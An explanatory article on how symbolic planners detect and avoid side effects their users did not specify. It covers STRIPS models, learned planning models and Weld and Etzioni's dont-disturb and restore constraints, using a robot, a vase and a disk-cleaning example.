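# Symbolic planners that recognise and avoid side effects their users did not specify

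## Planning from a symbolic model, and what a side effect is

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, called a planner, works out a course of action before anyone carries it out. The planner takes a description of the current situation, a list of available actions and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that achieves the goal. A symbolic planner models the world as a set of explicit facts, such as "the door is open" or "the robot is in the hall", and runs its search over those facts.

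If the model is accurate, the sequence will achieve the goal, but it may also change things the goal doesn't mention. People who set goals rarely list everything they want left alone, so a robot can break something on its way to the right room, and a program can free up disk space by deleting the only copy of a file. Such changes are side effects. A symbolic planner is well placed to deal with them because it predicts the outcome of each action before anything happens. If the model includes the relevant facts, the planner can find a side effect and avoid it, ask the user about it or warn the user.

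### States, actions and goals in STRIPS

The simplest standard language for such models takes its name from the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, a program for planning a robot's movements that Nilsson and Fikes described in *STRIPS* (1970). Their program held its facts as formulas of first-order logic and used a theorem prover to check which actions were possible. Present-day STRIPS is plainer. In the form that Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, use, a planning problem has four parts, ⟨F, I, A, G⟩:

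- F is a finite set of fluents, facts that are true or false at any moment and that actions can change.
- I is the initial state.
- A is the set of actions.
- G is the goal, a set of fluents that must be true at the end.

A state is simply the set of fluents that are true at one moment, and any fluent missing from the set counts as false. Each action a has a precondition list Pre(a), an add list Add(a) and a delete list Del(a). The action is possible in state s only if s contains everything in Pre(a), and the next state is then

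s′ = (s \ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a)

The new state consists of the current facts, minus those the action deletes, plus those it adds. A plan is a sequence of actions that can be applied in order from I and ends in a state containing all of G.

A fluent on neither list keeps its old value. Planning researchers call this the frame assumption, and Nilsson and Fikes adopted it to avoid work that an earlier planner by Cordell Green required. In Green's planner, the person writing the model had to state in a separate axiom that objects stay put when the robot moves, and the planner might then have to prove, after each movement, that a particular box was still where it had been. The drawback of the frame assumption is that if the person writing the model forgets one of an action's effects, the planner will predict that the effect does not occur.

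A state satisfies the goal if it contains all the fluents in G, whatever else it contains. With 20 fluents and a goal that names one of them, 524,288 of the 1,048,576 possible states count as success, and the goal test does not rank them. STRIPS assumes that facts left out of an action's description persist, but it has no default for facts left out of a goal. A person who tells a robot to go to the study usually has such a default in mind, something like "and leave the place as you found it", but the formal goal doesn't include it unless somebody adds it.

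Ordinary STRIPS planning is also a form of classical planning, which makes strong simplifying assumptions. Nau (2025), in *Deterministic Representation and Acting*, a set of lecture slides for a current textbook, lists them: a finite and static world, a single actor, full knowledge of the state, actions whose outcomes are certain, and no outside events. Nau points out that most real environments break these assumptions, but they make it easy to tell what a plan has changed. If nobody else acts and nothing happens by itself, the plan caused every difference between the first state and the last.

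### A robot, two paths and a vase

Suppose a robot stands in the hall of a house and must reach the study. It can go through the corridor, which takes two moves, or through the kitchen and the dining room, which takes three. A vase stands in the corridor, and the robot is too wide to get past without knocking it over. The model needs six fluents, one for each of the five places the robot might be and one for "the vase is intact". The initial state is {in hall, vase intact} and the goal is {in study}.

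| Move | Precondition | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall to corridor | in hall | in corridor | in hall, vase intact |
| Corridor to study | in corridor | in study | in corridor |
| Hall to kitchen | in hall | in kitchen | in hall |
| Kitchen to dining room | in kitchen | in dining room | in kitchen |
| Dining room to study | in dining room | in study | in dining room |

The corridor plan takes the robot from {in hall, vase intact} to {in corridor} and then to {in study}. The kitchen plan passes through {in kitchen, vase intact} and {in dining room, vase intact} and ends at {in study, vase intact}. Both final states contain "in study", so both plans are valid.

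Which plan the planner chooses depends on what it minimises. Nau calls a solution shortest if no other has fewer actions and optimal if no other has a lower total cost. Each action is usually given a cost of 1, so the corridor plan is better by either standard, with two actions against three. The planner has made no error. Its model includes the broken vase, but that fact doesn't affect the choice.

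Adding "vase intact" to the goal would fix this case, since the corridor sequence would no longer be a plan, but it would fix only this case. The same house holds lamps, rugs, closed doors and sleeping cats, and a person who remembers to list the vase may forget one of these. The addition also turns a preference into an absolute requirement. If someone locks the dining room, the planner will report that the robot cannot reach the study, even though the owner might well have given up the vase, or at least have wanted to hear about the choice.

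Much of the research on side effects uses a richer model than STRIPS called the Markov decision process (MDP), in which actions can have uncertain outcomes. *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (Guestrin, Koller and colleagues, 2011) defines an MDP by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward R(x, a) for taking action a in state x, and a probability P(x′ | x, a) of landing in state x′ afterwards. Because outcomes vary, the solution is a policy, a rule that gives the action to take in each state, rather than a fixed sequence of actions. The best policy has the highest expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. An MDP is factored when each state is a list of values for separate features. The paper's example is an administrator who looks after m computers and can reboot one at each step. Each machine is either working or down, so m features describe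 2^m states, and the model stays small because a machine's next condition depends only on its current condition, its neighbours' conditions and whether it is rebooted. In a ring of four, a working machine stays up with probability 0.95 if the neighbour that influences it is working and 0.475 if that neighbour is down. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes a household robot's surroundings in the same way, with features for the robot's location and for each door, carpet and box.

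The vase problem remains in a symbolic model. If the vase is a feature with two values and the robot loses one unit of reward per move, the best policy still goes through the corridor, because the reward does not depend on the vase.

### What counts as a side effect

Klassen and colleagues define a side effect as any change to the state that results from executing the plan and was not explicitly prescribed by the goal. For STRIPS, they turn this into a test that a program can run by comparing the states before and after a plan π. A fluent is a side effect of π if it was false at the start, is true at the end and does not appear in the goal G. The loss of any fluent that was true at the start is also a side effect if the fluent is false at the end.

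On this test the corridor plan has two side effects, because the vase is no longer intact and the robot is no longer in the hall. The kitchen plan has only the second. The robot's absence from the hall counts, even though the robot cannot reach the study without leaving the hall, because a STRIPS goal lists only facts that should become true and so excludes everything a plan deletes. The definition covers changes the plan needs as well as accidental ones. If the robot has to open a door to get through, and the door is still open at the end, the open door counts, although few people would ordinarily call it a side effect. A door that the robot opens and then shuts does not count, because the test compares only the initial and final states.

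Under this definition, a side effect can be good, bad or neither. Whether the model represents a change, whether the goal includes it and whether anyone minds it are three separate questions.

The model can fail to show a change in two ways. It may have no fluent for the thing that changes. Without "vase intact", both plans in the example end in the same state {in study}, so no method of comparing states could tell them apart. Or the fluent may exist but be missing from the action's delete list, in which case the frame assumption keeps the vase whole in the model after it has broken in reality. With such cases in mind, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, a position paper from the same year, redefined a side effect as a change in the real world and not just in the planner's state. A plan that breaks an unmodelled vase now has a side effect that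 the planner has missed, whereas the earlier definition counted no side effect involving the vase.

It is easy to check whether a change is part of the goal by looking the fluent up in G, but the result reveals little about what the user wanted. Zhang and colleagues point out that a cleaning robot will change its position and battery level, which any user would expect, and may also leave doors open, which lets the cat out. None of these changes appears in the instruction to clean the floor.

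A STRIPS problem on its own doesn't specify whether anyone minds a side effect. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2021) describe a robot that scratches a wall and detects the scratch, but has no information that scratches are unwelcome and so no reason to avoid the next one. They use the term "negative side effect" only for undesired changes, and note that these differ in how repairable they are: a painter can cover marks on a wall, but a broken vase can't be restored. Whether a change is undesired can also depend on whom one asks. In an example from Klassen and colleagues, a robot finishes its work still holding a screwdriver, which is convenient for the robot's next job but a nuisance to everyone else who needs the tool. To avoid only the harmful changes, a planner therefore needs information that isn't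 in the model or the goal, or a general assumption in its place.

### Where the concern came from

Weld and Etzioni raised this worry within classical planning in 1994, before most of the work on it, in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being. They imagined a construction robot that fills a pothole as instructed but leaves its steamroller, some lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. They also imagined a software agent that is told to bring disk use below 90 per cent and does so by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody had backed up. "Not all ways of satisfying a human order are equally good," they wrote, and sometimes it is better not to carry out the order at all. They proposed two kinds of standing constraint on plans.

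The modern literature mostly starts from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which lists side effects among five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. The vase example comes from this paper. A robot must move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the way. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. A designer who foresees this can penalise breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every possible disruption. An agent whose objective covers only one aspect of a large environment is indifferent to all the others, so it may do great damage for a tiny gain in the task, such as the one move gained in the house above.

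Amodei and colleagues accept that a robot need not avoid a side effect everyone likes, but they expect side effects to be harmful on average, because people have often arranged their surroundings to suit themselves and a disturbance moves things away from that arrangement. This is a sensible reason for caution when nothing else is known. It is little help in judging any single change, though, and a detailed model will record many changes as trivial as the robot leaving the hall. Amodei and colleagues also argue for solving the problem generally rather than task by task, since knocking over furniture is bad whether the robot is painting or cleaning.

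They had learning agents in mind, and most of the research that followed used MDPs. In 2022 Klassen and colleagues still described incomplete objectives as an overlooked topic in classical planning. They suggest that this may be because researchers design planning models by hand for particular tasks, often without the symbols needed to represent a side effect. The position paper adds that the same person usually developed the model and the goal together, which kept the two "in harmony". Someone who writes a model to get a robot to the study will either not think of the vase, so the model has no fluent for it, or will think of it and can protect it in the goal. A model that includes the vase is therefore hardly ever paired with a goal that ignores it. The field's standard tests would not have exposed the problem either, because, as Klassen and colleagues observe, the benchmarks of the International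 Planning Competition treat each goal as a complete statement of what its author wants.

Weld and Etzioni's disk-cleaning agent fits this explanation rather well. They wanted a general-purpose agent that could take orders from different users, so the person giving an order might not be the person who described the actions. The same is true when a program learns its model from data and the user who states the goal has never read the model.

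## Where a detailed description of the state comes from

Klassen and colleagues argue in their 2022 position paper that using learned models can make side effects both more likely and easier to avoid. A user who didn't build the model is more likely to state a goal that leaves something out. But a learned general-purpose model might also contain far more facts than anyone would write down for a single task, and a planner can check all of them before it acts. That benefit depends on learning methods producing detailed models, and so far most of them don't.

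### Six ways a goal ends up incomplete

Klassen and colleagues list six situations in which someone might give a planner an incomplete goal. Extra fluents help with some of them and make others worse.

1. The user doesn't foresee the change. Someone sends a robot across a room without thinking of the vase in its path. If the model has a fluent for the vase, the planner can spot the breakage even though the user didn't.
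2. The user misunderstands what a fluent refers to. A learned model may label some objects "small", and the user may not know how small an object must be to qualify. More fluents don't help, and each new one is another label to misread.
3. The user doesn't know which fluents exist. Someone who wants the rug kept dry can't put that in the goal without knowing that the model has a fluent for wet rugs. A longer list makes this harder for the user, though the planner can still go through the whole list.
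4. The model has no fluent for the change. Without "vase intact", nobody can ask directly for the vase to survive. This is purely a lack of vocabulary, and a richer vocabulary cures it.
5. The model predicts an action's effects wrongly. It has the fluent but shows the vase surviving the collision, so the user sees no need to protect it. Adding "vase intact" to the goal wouldn't help either, because the corridor plan would still pass the goal test in the model.
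6. The user expects common sense. A person who asks someone to hurry through a crowd doesn't add "without injuring anyone". Fluents for injuries would let the planner predict them, but it would still need a rule that injuries are bad.

If the user is unaware of a danger, or of the fluent that represents it, the extra facts in a detailed state description are useful only if the planner can act on them. Klassen and colleagues mention two ways to do this in the slides for their paper. The planner can try to change as few fluents as possible, or it can ask a person which changes matter.

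They also expect more users to rely on common sense as programs begin to turn ordinary language into planning goals. Even a limit the user states may not reach the planner. Burns, Hughes and Sycara (2024), in *Aligning LLM+PDDL Symbolic Plans with Human Objective Specifications through Evolutionary Algorithm Guidance*, had GPT-4 translate plain English requests into formal constraints for a simulated operation to clear a waterway. One request, "Don't remove any underwater debris", concerned a side effect. Over 277 requests, GPT-4's translation led to a valid plan that respected the request 32.49 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 47.65 per cent when a second program searched altered versions of the translation and a trained network judged the resulting plans. GPT-4 is an old model and newer ones probably translate better, but a user who can't read the formal version still has no easy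 way to tell whether the translation is good.

### Who chooses the fluents

Symbolic models are often written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which covers STRIPS and several extensions of it. A modeller writes a predicate such as on(x, y) once, and the planner fills its slots with objects to get fluents such as "the cup is on the table". With 30 objects, a single two-slot predicate yields up to 900 fluents, which the modeller doesn't have to list separately. Actions have slots too, so one description of "pick up x" covers every object in the house. Planning researchers call such a model a domain, and it can come from several places.

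| Source of the model | What goes in | What comes out | Who chooses the fluents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Knowledge of the task | A PDDL file | The same person |
| Action traces | Sequences of actions that worked | Unnamed predicates, with preconditions and effects | The algorithm, from what the actions appear to change |
| State graphs or images | States or pictures before and after each action | Predicates and action descriptions | A person or a vision-language model supplies candidates, and an optimiser keeps a few |
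| A language model | A description in words, sometimes with example transitions | A PDDL file or a program | Usually whoever wrote the description |

Handwritten models can be very small. *Learning Lifted STRIPS Models from Action Traces Alone* (Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner, 2024) uses 14 domains in its experiments, nearly all standard in the field, and actions in each can change only two to six predicates. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes through a warehouse, they can change two. A plan in such a domain can damage little, because the domain's author left out everything the puzzle doesn't need.

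### Learning from sequences of actions

Gösgens and colleagues used these domains to test SIFT, a program that learns a model from action traces alone. It never sees a state, so it has to work out for itself which facts the actions change. Take a trace from a delivery robot: pick up parcel 1 in cell A, move from A to B, drop parcel 1 in B, pick up parcel 1 in B. SIFT might start with the hypothesis that there is some fact about a parcel that changes when the robot picks the parcel up or drops it, and at no other time. It assumes that every effect really changes the state, so two consecutive changes to the same fact must have opposite signs:

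sign(pick) ≠ sign(drop)

The trace fits if picking up makes the fact true and dropping makes it false, and a person would recognise the fact as "the robot is holding the parcel". If only picking up changed the fact, nothing would change it back between the trace's two pick-ups of the same parcel. One pick-up would then have to make the fact true and the other make it false, so SIFT rejects this hypothesis. It tests every candidate this way and turns those that pass into predicates. It then gives each action, as preconditions, the facts that held every time the action occurred.

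SIFT learned models from five random traces per domain, and in 12 of the 14 domains these models passed every test on larger problems. Traces of 25 to 800 actions were enough. SIFT failed on Sokoban and on a domain with locked doors, where random moves soon lead to dead ends. It succeeded on both when it was given samples of the state graph instead.

These are strong results for planning, but they carry over poorly to side effects. SIFT can't detect a fact that stays the same throughout the traces, so if nobody broke anything while recording them, the model will contain no breakages. SIFT also has trouble with damage that is never undone. In the robot's house, the first move into the corridor deletes "vase intact", so the second has nothing to delete. If a trace contains both trips, SIFT must reject "vase intact", because only this move changes it. A modeller could give the trip past a broken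 vase a different action name, but would have to notice the vase first.

The predicates also come without names. SIFT identifies each by the actions that change it, so a user who wants to protect something must first work out which predicate describes it. Some predicates duplicate one another. SIFT kept 26 for the sliding-tile puzzle, where the original model has two changing predicates. A planner that measured disturbance by counting changed fluents could count one moved tile many times.

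*Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information* (Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner, 2026) requires less information in the traces. A full STRIPS trace names every object that the action's description mentions, including some an observer is unlikely to record, such as the cell where the robot drops a parcel. The newer program can learn the delivery domain from bare commands such as "up, right, pick up" if it can also observe the robot's position, the layout of the grid and any parcel in the robot's own cell, and if no cell holds more than one parcel. A person has to choose more of the vocabulary in advance when the traces record less, although the program still works out "holding" unaided.

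### Learning from images and state graphs

Other methods start from the states themselves. *Learning First-Order Symbolic Planning Representations That Are Grounded* (Occhipinti, Bonet and Geffner, 2022) uses pictures, and assumes that a vision program has already broken them down into objects and five relations: left of, below, overlapping, smaller than, and shape. The data also shows which pictures can follow each picture when an agent takes a given action. The learning program combines the basic relations into larger predicates, such as "some block is above this one", and searches for the simplest model that represents different pictures as different states and has transitions that match those in the data.

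Requiring different pictures to give different states helps detect side effects. If a broken vase differs from a whole one in any of the five relations, the model must contain a fact that separates them. But Occhipinti and colleagues also describe a variation that only has to separate goal states from other states. This permits a simpler model, which may treat the study as being in the same state whether a vase down the corridor is broken or whole.

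Neural networks that learn directly from raw images don't need anyone to choose the relations, but their results are hard for people to read. Occhipinti and colleagues cite one such system that produced 518,400 actions for a problem with three blocks.

A vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, can propose readable predicates that nobody listed beforehand. In *VisualPredicator* (2024), the model gives each predicate a name, the types of object it applies to and a description in words, then writes code to test whether it holds. In *From Pixels to Predicates*, Athalye, Kumar and colleagues (2025) showed a vision-language model images from fewer than 15 demonstrations of household tasks and asked it to propose facts that might matter. It proposed predicates such as "no objects on top of this table" and labelled each as true or false in every image. An optimiser then kept a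 compact subset that made planning efficient. With the model built from these predicates, a four-legged robot could handle a new room and a new goal, such as taking an eraser out of a bin, wiping a table and putting the eraser back.

Labels like these are often wrong. In the household tests in *ViPlan* (2025), even the best models read facts such as "next to", "open" and "reachable" correctly less than 90 per cent of the time. These errors add up in a detailed model. If a program reads 100 facts before and after an action that changes none of them, and each reading has an independent 90 per cent chance of being correct, a learner comparing the two sets will find about 18 changes that never happened. This gives Athalye and colleagues a practical reason to discard unreliable predicates, but "the vase has a crack in it" could easily be one of them.

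### Models that language models write

A language model can also write the planning model from a description. *Text2World* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 language models on 101 domains. For each domain, the language model received a general description, every predicate with an explanation, and every action with a short summary that deliberately left out its preconditions and effects, which the language model had to fill in. The predicates therefore came from the people who wrote the original files, and the test measured how well a language model could connect them to the actions.

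The researchers scored the effects with F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that falls when the model leaves out a correct effect or adds a wrong one. DeepSeek-R1 did best, with 58.8 on its first attempt and 67.3 after up to three rounds of fixing syntax errors. The researchers also checked another model's mistakes by hand and found that most came from missing preconditions or effects. When an effect is missing, the planner can't recognise it as a side effect.

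Later in 2025, *Agent2World* by Hu, Xia and colleagues divided the work among several agents. One searches the web for background that the description omits, one writes the model, and two test it, one by writing small checks and the other by trying out tasks in it. The researchers built the testers because fixed checks miss errors that appear only when the model runs, such as inconsistent updates to the state. With GPT-4.1-mini in every role, F1 for effects was 68.2, compared with 34.9 for a single attempt.

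Most of that improvement seems to come from files that now parse. Both papers' averages appear to count a file that doesn't parse as zero, so dividing the average by the share of files that parse gives a rough average for those files alone.

| Method | Valid files (%) | F1 for effects | Rough F1 among valid files |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first attempt | 72.3 | 58.8 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with corrections | 89.1 | 67.3 | 76 |
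| GPT-4.1-mini, first attempt | 45.5 | 34.9 | 77 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, one agent with tools | 79.2 | 66.0 | 83 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, team of agents | 93.1 | 68.2 | 73 |

The scores in the last column don't rise steadily. Perhaps the files that parse only after repair describe harder domains, but a model that runs clearly doesn't always have accurate effects. A model that misses one effect in five and gets one in five of its stated effects wrong has an F1 of 80. Today's language models are much stronger than these and should do better. The *Text2World* benchmark also excludes domains with more than 40 predicates or 20 actions, so it doesn't test how well any language model would write the very detailed models that side-effect detection needs.

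How developers check a generated model also affects whether they notice missing side effects. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) uses known plans and landmarks as feedback, where landmarks are facts that every successful plan must make true at some point. This feedback exposes errors that stop a plan from working, but leaving out a side effect usually doesn't stop one. If the generated model omits the breaking of the vase, for example, the known plan through the corridor still reaches the study.

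Language models also write world models as ordinary programs. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes programs ranging from ones that draw web pages to full simulators. Such a program gives the same answer every time, and a person can read and replay it, which are advantages over asking a language model to predict each outcome directly.

In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game and records of five random playthroughs. Gemini wrote a Python program for the game and revised it until the program reproduced the records or the budget ran out. For four games with hidden information, the programs predicted 98 to 100 per cent of new transitions correctly. For gin rummy, which has a complicated scoring phase, accuracy was only 75 to 79 per cent. Yet a planner using the faulty gin rummy program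 still did at least as well as Gemini playing directly, because Gemini played the game so badly. Success at a task therefore doesn't show that the planner's model is accurate.

High accuracy can also be misleading. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) had models from the GPT-5 family write a program for a small board game from rules that omitted a tie-break. The tie-break decides 2.5 per cent of random games but about half of the games between competent players. A program without it can predict every sampled transition correctly, and it is right on more than 98 per cent of the states the planner visits. But a planner with this gap in its model won only 40.4 per cent of its games (counting draws as half a win), compared with 49.5 per cent for one with the full rules.

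If a rule comes up in a fraction r of random games, the chance that a test of N games never triggers it is

(1 − r)^N

A test of 20 games misses the tie-break 60 per cent of the time, and a test of 100 games misses it 8 per cent of the time. If a rule comes up once in 10,000 games, a test of 100 games misses it 99 per cent of the time. Many harmful side effects are probably also rare in random behaviour, but certain to happen once a planner finds that the shortest route goes past the vase.

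Supplying more examples didn't solve the problem. When Aguilar Martín added transitions in which the missing rule applied, the language models still encoded the rules in the text and failed to infer the missing one. Better-chosen tests did help. In another game, 2,000 random playthroughs did not reveal an error in a hand-built model, but replacing one of them with a game played by a competent planner exposed it. For a household robot, the equivalent would be to test the model on the plans the planner proposes, which requires a trustworthy record of what those plans do in a real house.

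### Keeping only what the task needs

All these errors are accidental, but some methods omit effects on purpose. Kumar, McClinton and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Efficient Abstract Planning Models that Choose What to Predict*, noticed that robots' actions change a great many facts that have nothing to do with the task. When a robot moves to pick up one book, several other books and boxes may come within reach, and which ones depends on how they happen to lie. A learner that tries to predict all of this needs a separate rule for nearly every arrangement. Kumar and colleagues' learner therefore works backwards from the goal to find the facts that a plan needs. After the last of n steps these are simply the goal, α_n = G. At each earlier point they are

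α_i = Pre(a_{i+1}) ∪ (α_{i+1} \ Add(a_{i+1}))

which means the preconditions of the next step, plus anything needed later that the next step doesn't itself supply. For the robot's trip through the corridor, this gives {in hall}, then {in corridor}, then {in study}.

The learner puts a fact on an action's add list only if it belongs to one of these sets. Suppose the model of the house records the damage as "glass on the floor". The move into the corridor adds that fact, but no later step needs it, so the learned action leaves it out. But the learned action must delete every fact that disappears in the demonstration, so it would delete "vase intact" if the model used that fluent instead. Whether the planner can predict the broken vase therefore depends on how the fluent is worded. The learned action can also delete too much. In the book example, it deletes "within reach" for every object except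 the chosen book, so the model predicts losses that may not occur.

The approach works very well for completing tasks. On a simulated book-sorting task, Kumar and colleagues' planner succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while every rival scored zero, including learners that try to predict all changes. In a painting task without irrelevant objects, one of those learners did about as well as the planner, with 99.0 per cent against 98.8. Adding irrelevant objects cut the learner's success rate to zero, while the planner's was 99.2 per cent.

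Researchers have good reasons to want small models. A detailed model needs more data and takes longer to search, and planning time grows as objects are added, which is a problem for side-effect methods too. A detailed model also adds trivial side effects. By Klassen and colleagues' definition, every book that comes within the robot's reach is a side effect, and if a planner reported them all, the user could easily miss the broken vase.

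The position paper ended by asking researchers to learn more of an action's effects than a particular objective requires. It argued that safety methods would otherwise be inadequate on learned models. But the methods described here still mostly favour the simplest model that explains the data, or the smallest set of predicates that makes planning fast.

As a compromise, a planner could search with a small model and then check the resulting plan with a larger one. A search may visit millions of states, whereas predicting the outcome of a ten-step plan takes only ten updates. Athalye and colleagues' system already generates a large pool of predicates and discards most of them, so the larger model could start from the discarded predicates. The check could reveal that the chosen route breaks the vase, but the planner would have to add the vase to its search model to find a different route.

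## Rules set in advance about what a plan may change

The most direct way to keep a planner from breaking the vase is to list the facts a plan must leave unchanged before anyone sets a goal, and have the planner check every plan against that list. Weld and Etzioni proposed two kinds of constraint for this in 1994, one that takes priority over the user's orders and one that applies only when it doesn't conflict with them.

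### Conditions a plan must never break

The overriding rule is dont-disturb(C), where C is a condition such as "the vase is intact". Take a plan of n actions, and let W₀ describe the world before the first action and Wⱼ the world after action j. The plan satisfies the rule if, for every j from 1 to n and every substitution θ,

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

The symbol ⊨ means that the description on its left makes the condition on its right true. C can contain variables, and θ replaces them with particular objects, so one rule about "file f" covers every file on a disk. If a program can carry out an order only by breaking a dont-disturb rule, it should refuse the order.

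The rule protects only what was true at the start. In Weld and Etzioni's example, the rule is that a user's files must be read-protected. If one file is already readable, the agent doesn't have to protect it, but it must not make any others readable.

Dont-disturb rules can never contradict one another, because a plan with no actions leaves the world as it was and so satisfies all of them. Rules that require a condition to be true, however, can conflict, as when one person wants a door always open and another wants it always shut. Weld and Etzioni note that no algorithm can decide in general whether a set of such demands is consistent. Even "P(x) and not P(x)" is a legal dont-disturb condition, which they read as an order to leave every instance of P as it is. This reading requires the planner to protect the two halves separately, since the whole is never true. Consistent rules can still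 rule out every plan for a particular goal, as a rule protecting the vase does when the dining room is locked.

### Deleting a file that has no backup

Weld and Etzioni show how this would restrain their disk-cleaning program, with the following rule:

dont-disturb(on-tape(f) ∨ exists(f))

One rule requires that, for every file f, either a backup tape holds a copy or the file still exists. The planner works backwards from the goal, adding actions to achieve whatever is still missing, and one candidate action is the command that deletes paper.tex. Before it adds an action, the planner checks each of the action's effects against each rule with the function violation(E, C), which returns the condition under which effect E would break rule C. If the function returns "false", the effect does not break the rule.

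Here the effect is that paper.tex no longer exists. That removes one half of the rule, so everything depends on the other half, and the function returns "paper.tex is not on tape". The planner then has four possible repairs:

1. Disavow. If the effect was already true at the start, the action does no new damage and the planner can add it. This doesn't apply, because paper.tex exists.
2. Confront. Some effects occur only under a condition, in the form "when S, then E". The planner can add such an action if it also plans to make S false beforehand. Deletion has no such condition.
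3. Evade. The planner can make sure that the condition returned by the test is false once the action is over. In this case it adds a step that copies paper.tex to tape before deleting it.
4. Refuse. The planner drops the action and looks for another way to free the space.

The program must either archive the file or find something else to delete. Under dont-disturb(vase intact), the test returns "true" for the robot's move into the corridor, because the vase was whole at the start, moving there always breaks it, and the rule has no second half that could allow the move. The planner can only reject the move, and it then finds the route through the kitchen.

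The test is quick, with each call taking time proportional to e × c, where e is the number of effects the action has and c is the number of basic facts in the rule. The rules' effect on the whole search is harder to estimate. Refusing actions leaves fewer options to explore, which may speed the planner up, but it can also force the planner to search much deeper for a safe plan, or to search forever when there isn't one.

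The rule is only as reliable as the model's record of which files are on tape. If the user has edited paper.tex since the last backup but the model still lists it as on tape, the planner will find no conflict and delete the new work.

### Cleaning up afterwards

A dont-disturb rule is often too strict. A program that searches old mail has to uncompress some files on the way, and the user only minds if they are still uncompressed at the end. For such cases Weld and Etzioni define restore(C). A plan with final state Wₙ and goal G satisfies it if, for every substitution θ,

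if W₀ ⊨ Cθ then (Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ)

The planner now checks only the final state, and it ignores any change that the goal itself requires. As before, the agent doesn't have to clean up messes that were there when it received the order.

The planner handles these rules in two phases. In the first, it ignores tidiness and finds a plan that achieves the goal without breaking any dont-disturb rule. In the second, it goes through the plan's actions, runs the violation test on each effect, and adds a cleanup goal for every protected fact that was true at the start but that the plan has made false. It then extends the plan to achieve these new goals. Cleanup actions can also make a mess, as when wiping a countertop drops crumbs on a clean floor, so the planner tests them too. If it runs out of ways to achieve a cleanup goal, it abandons that goal and moves on to the next.

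This can fail even when a tidy plan exists. Suppose either of two actions, Ax and Ay, would achieve the goal, but only Ax makes a mess that no other action can clear up. If the planner picks Ax in the first phase, the second phase can't repair the damage. In the robot's house, for example, a planner given restore(vase intact) might choose the corridor because it is shorter, post "vase intact" as a cleanup goal, find no action that mends a vase, and give up on that goal. The kitchen route would have avoided the problem, but the planner doesn't reconsider its choice. Weld and Etzioni point out that it could, at the risk of having to search through every way of achieving the original goal.

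They had not encountered this failure in the cases they investigated, and they offer two reasons. Most actions in software and in kitchens are reversible, partly because people have arranged those places to be easy to tidy. They also conjecture that a planner can usually achieve cleanup goals one at a time, in any order, without undoing earlier ones. Where both conditions hold, the extra work grows only in proportion to the number of cleanup goals. But a restore rule protects poorly against damage that can't be repaired. To protect a vase, the owner would need dont-disturb, and would have to accept that the robot will sometimes refuse to go to the study.

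### Rules about every state along the way

Planning languages later acquired rules of a similar kind. PDDL3, a version of PDDL that first appeared at the 2006 International Planning Competition, lets a modeller constrain the whole sequence of states a plan passes through. Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues (2025), in *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning*, define five such constraints:

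| Constraint | A plan satisfies it if | Household example |
|---|---|---|
| Always φ | φ is true in every state | The vase is intact |
| Sometime φ | φ is true in at least one state | The robot visits its charger |
| At most once φ | φ is true during no more than one unbroken stretch | The front door opens only once |
| Sometime before (φ, ψ) | whenever φ is true, ψ was true in an earlier state | A file is gone only if it was once on tape |
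| Sometime after (φ, ψ) | whenever φ is true, ψ is true then or later | If a tap is running, it is later off |

An "always" rule resembles dont-disturb but also applies to the initial state. If someone broke the vase yesterday, a rule that the vase must always be intact is violated before the robot moves, and Mantenoglou and colleagues' first algorithm reports that the problem is unsolvable. The robot then couldn't do any job in the house, whereas dont-disturb would let it carry on. A program can reproduce the older dont-disturb behaviour by writing "always" rules only for facts that are true at the start.

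"Sometime before" also differs from Weld and Etzioni's backup rule because it only requires that a tape held the file at some earlier moment. A plan that copies the file, deletes it and then wipes the tape would satisfy this requirement. The dont-disturb rule forbids wiping the tape, because afterwards neither the copy nor the file exists.

PDDL3 constraints can be strong or soft. *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) added the soft ones so that users could express what makes one valid plan better than another. A soft rule about the vase would let a planner compare the corridor and the kitchen before committing to either, which avoids the trouble with Ax and Ay. But someone then has to decide how much the vase is worth compared with an extra move. Work on robot safety tends to use strong constraints. In *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), for example, a plan must never place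 a block on top of a fragile one.

Most planners can't read these constraints directly, so researchers often rewrite the problem as an ordinary one that an existing planner can solve. This is called compilation. For an "always" rule, the compiler gives each action an extra precondition, namely that the rule will still hold after the action. It works this out by regression, which replaces each fact f in the rule with

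(a makes f true) or (f is already true and a does not make f false)

For "vase intact" and the move from hall to corridor, the first part of the formula is false because the move never mends a vase, and the second is false because the move always breaks it. The new precondition can never be met, so no valid plan can include the move. For the move from hall to kitchen, the formula reduces to "the vase is intact". For the backup rule and the command that deletes a file, it reduces to "the file is on tape", the condition that Weld and Etzioni's planner achieves by evading. The same formula therefore covers confronting, evading and refusing.

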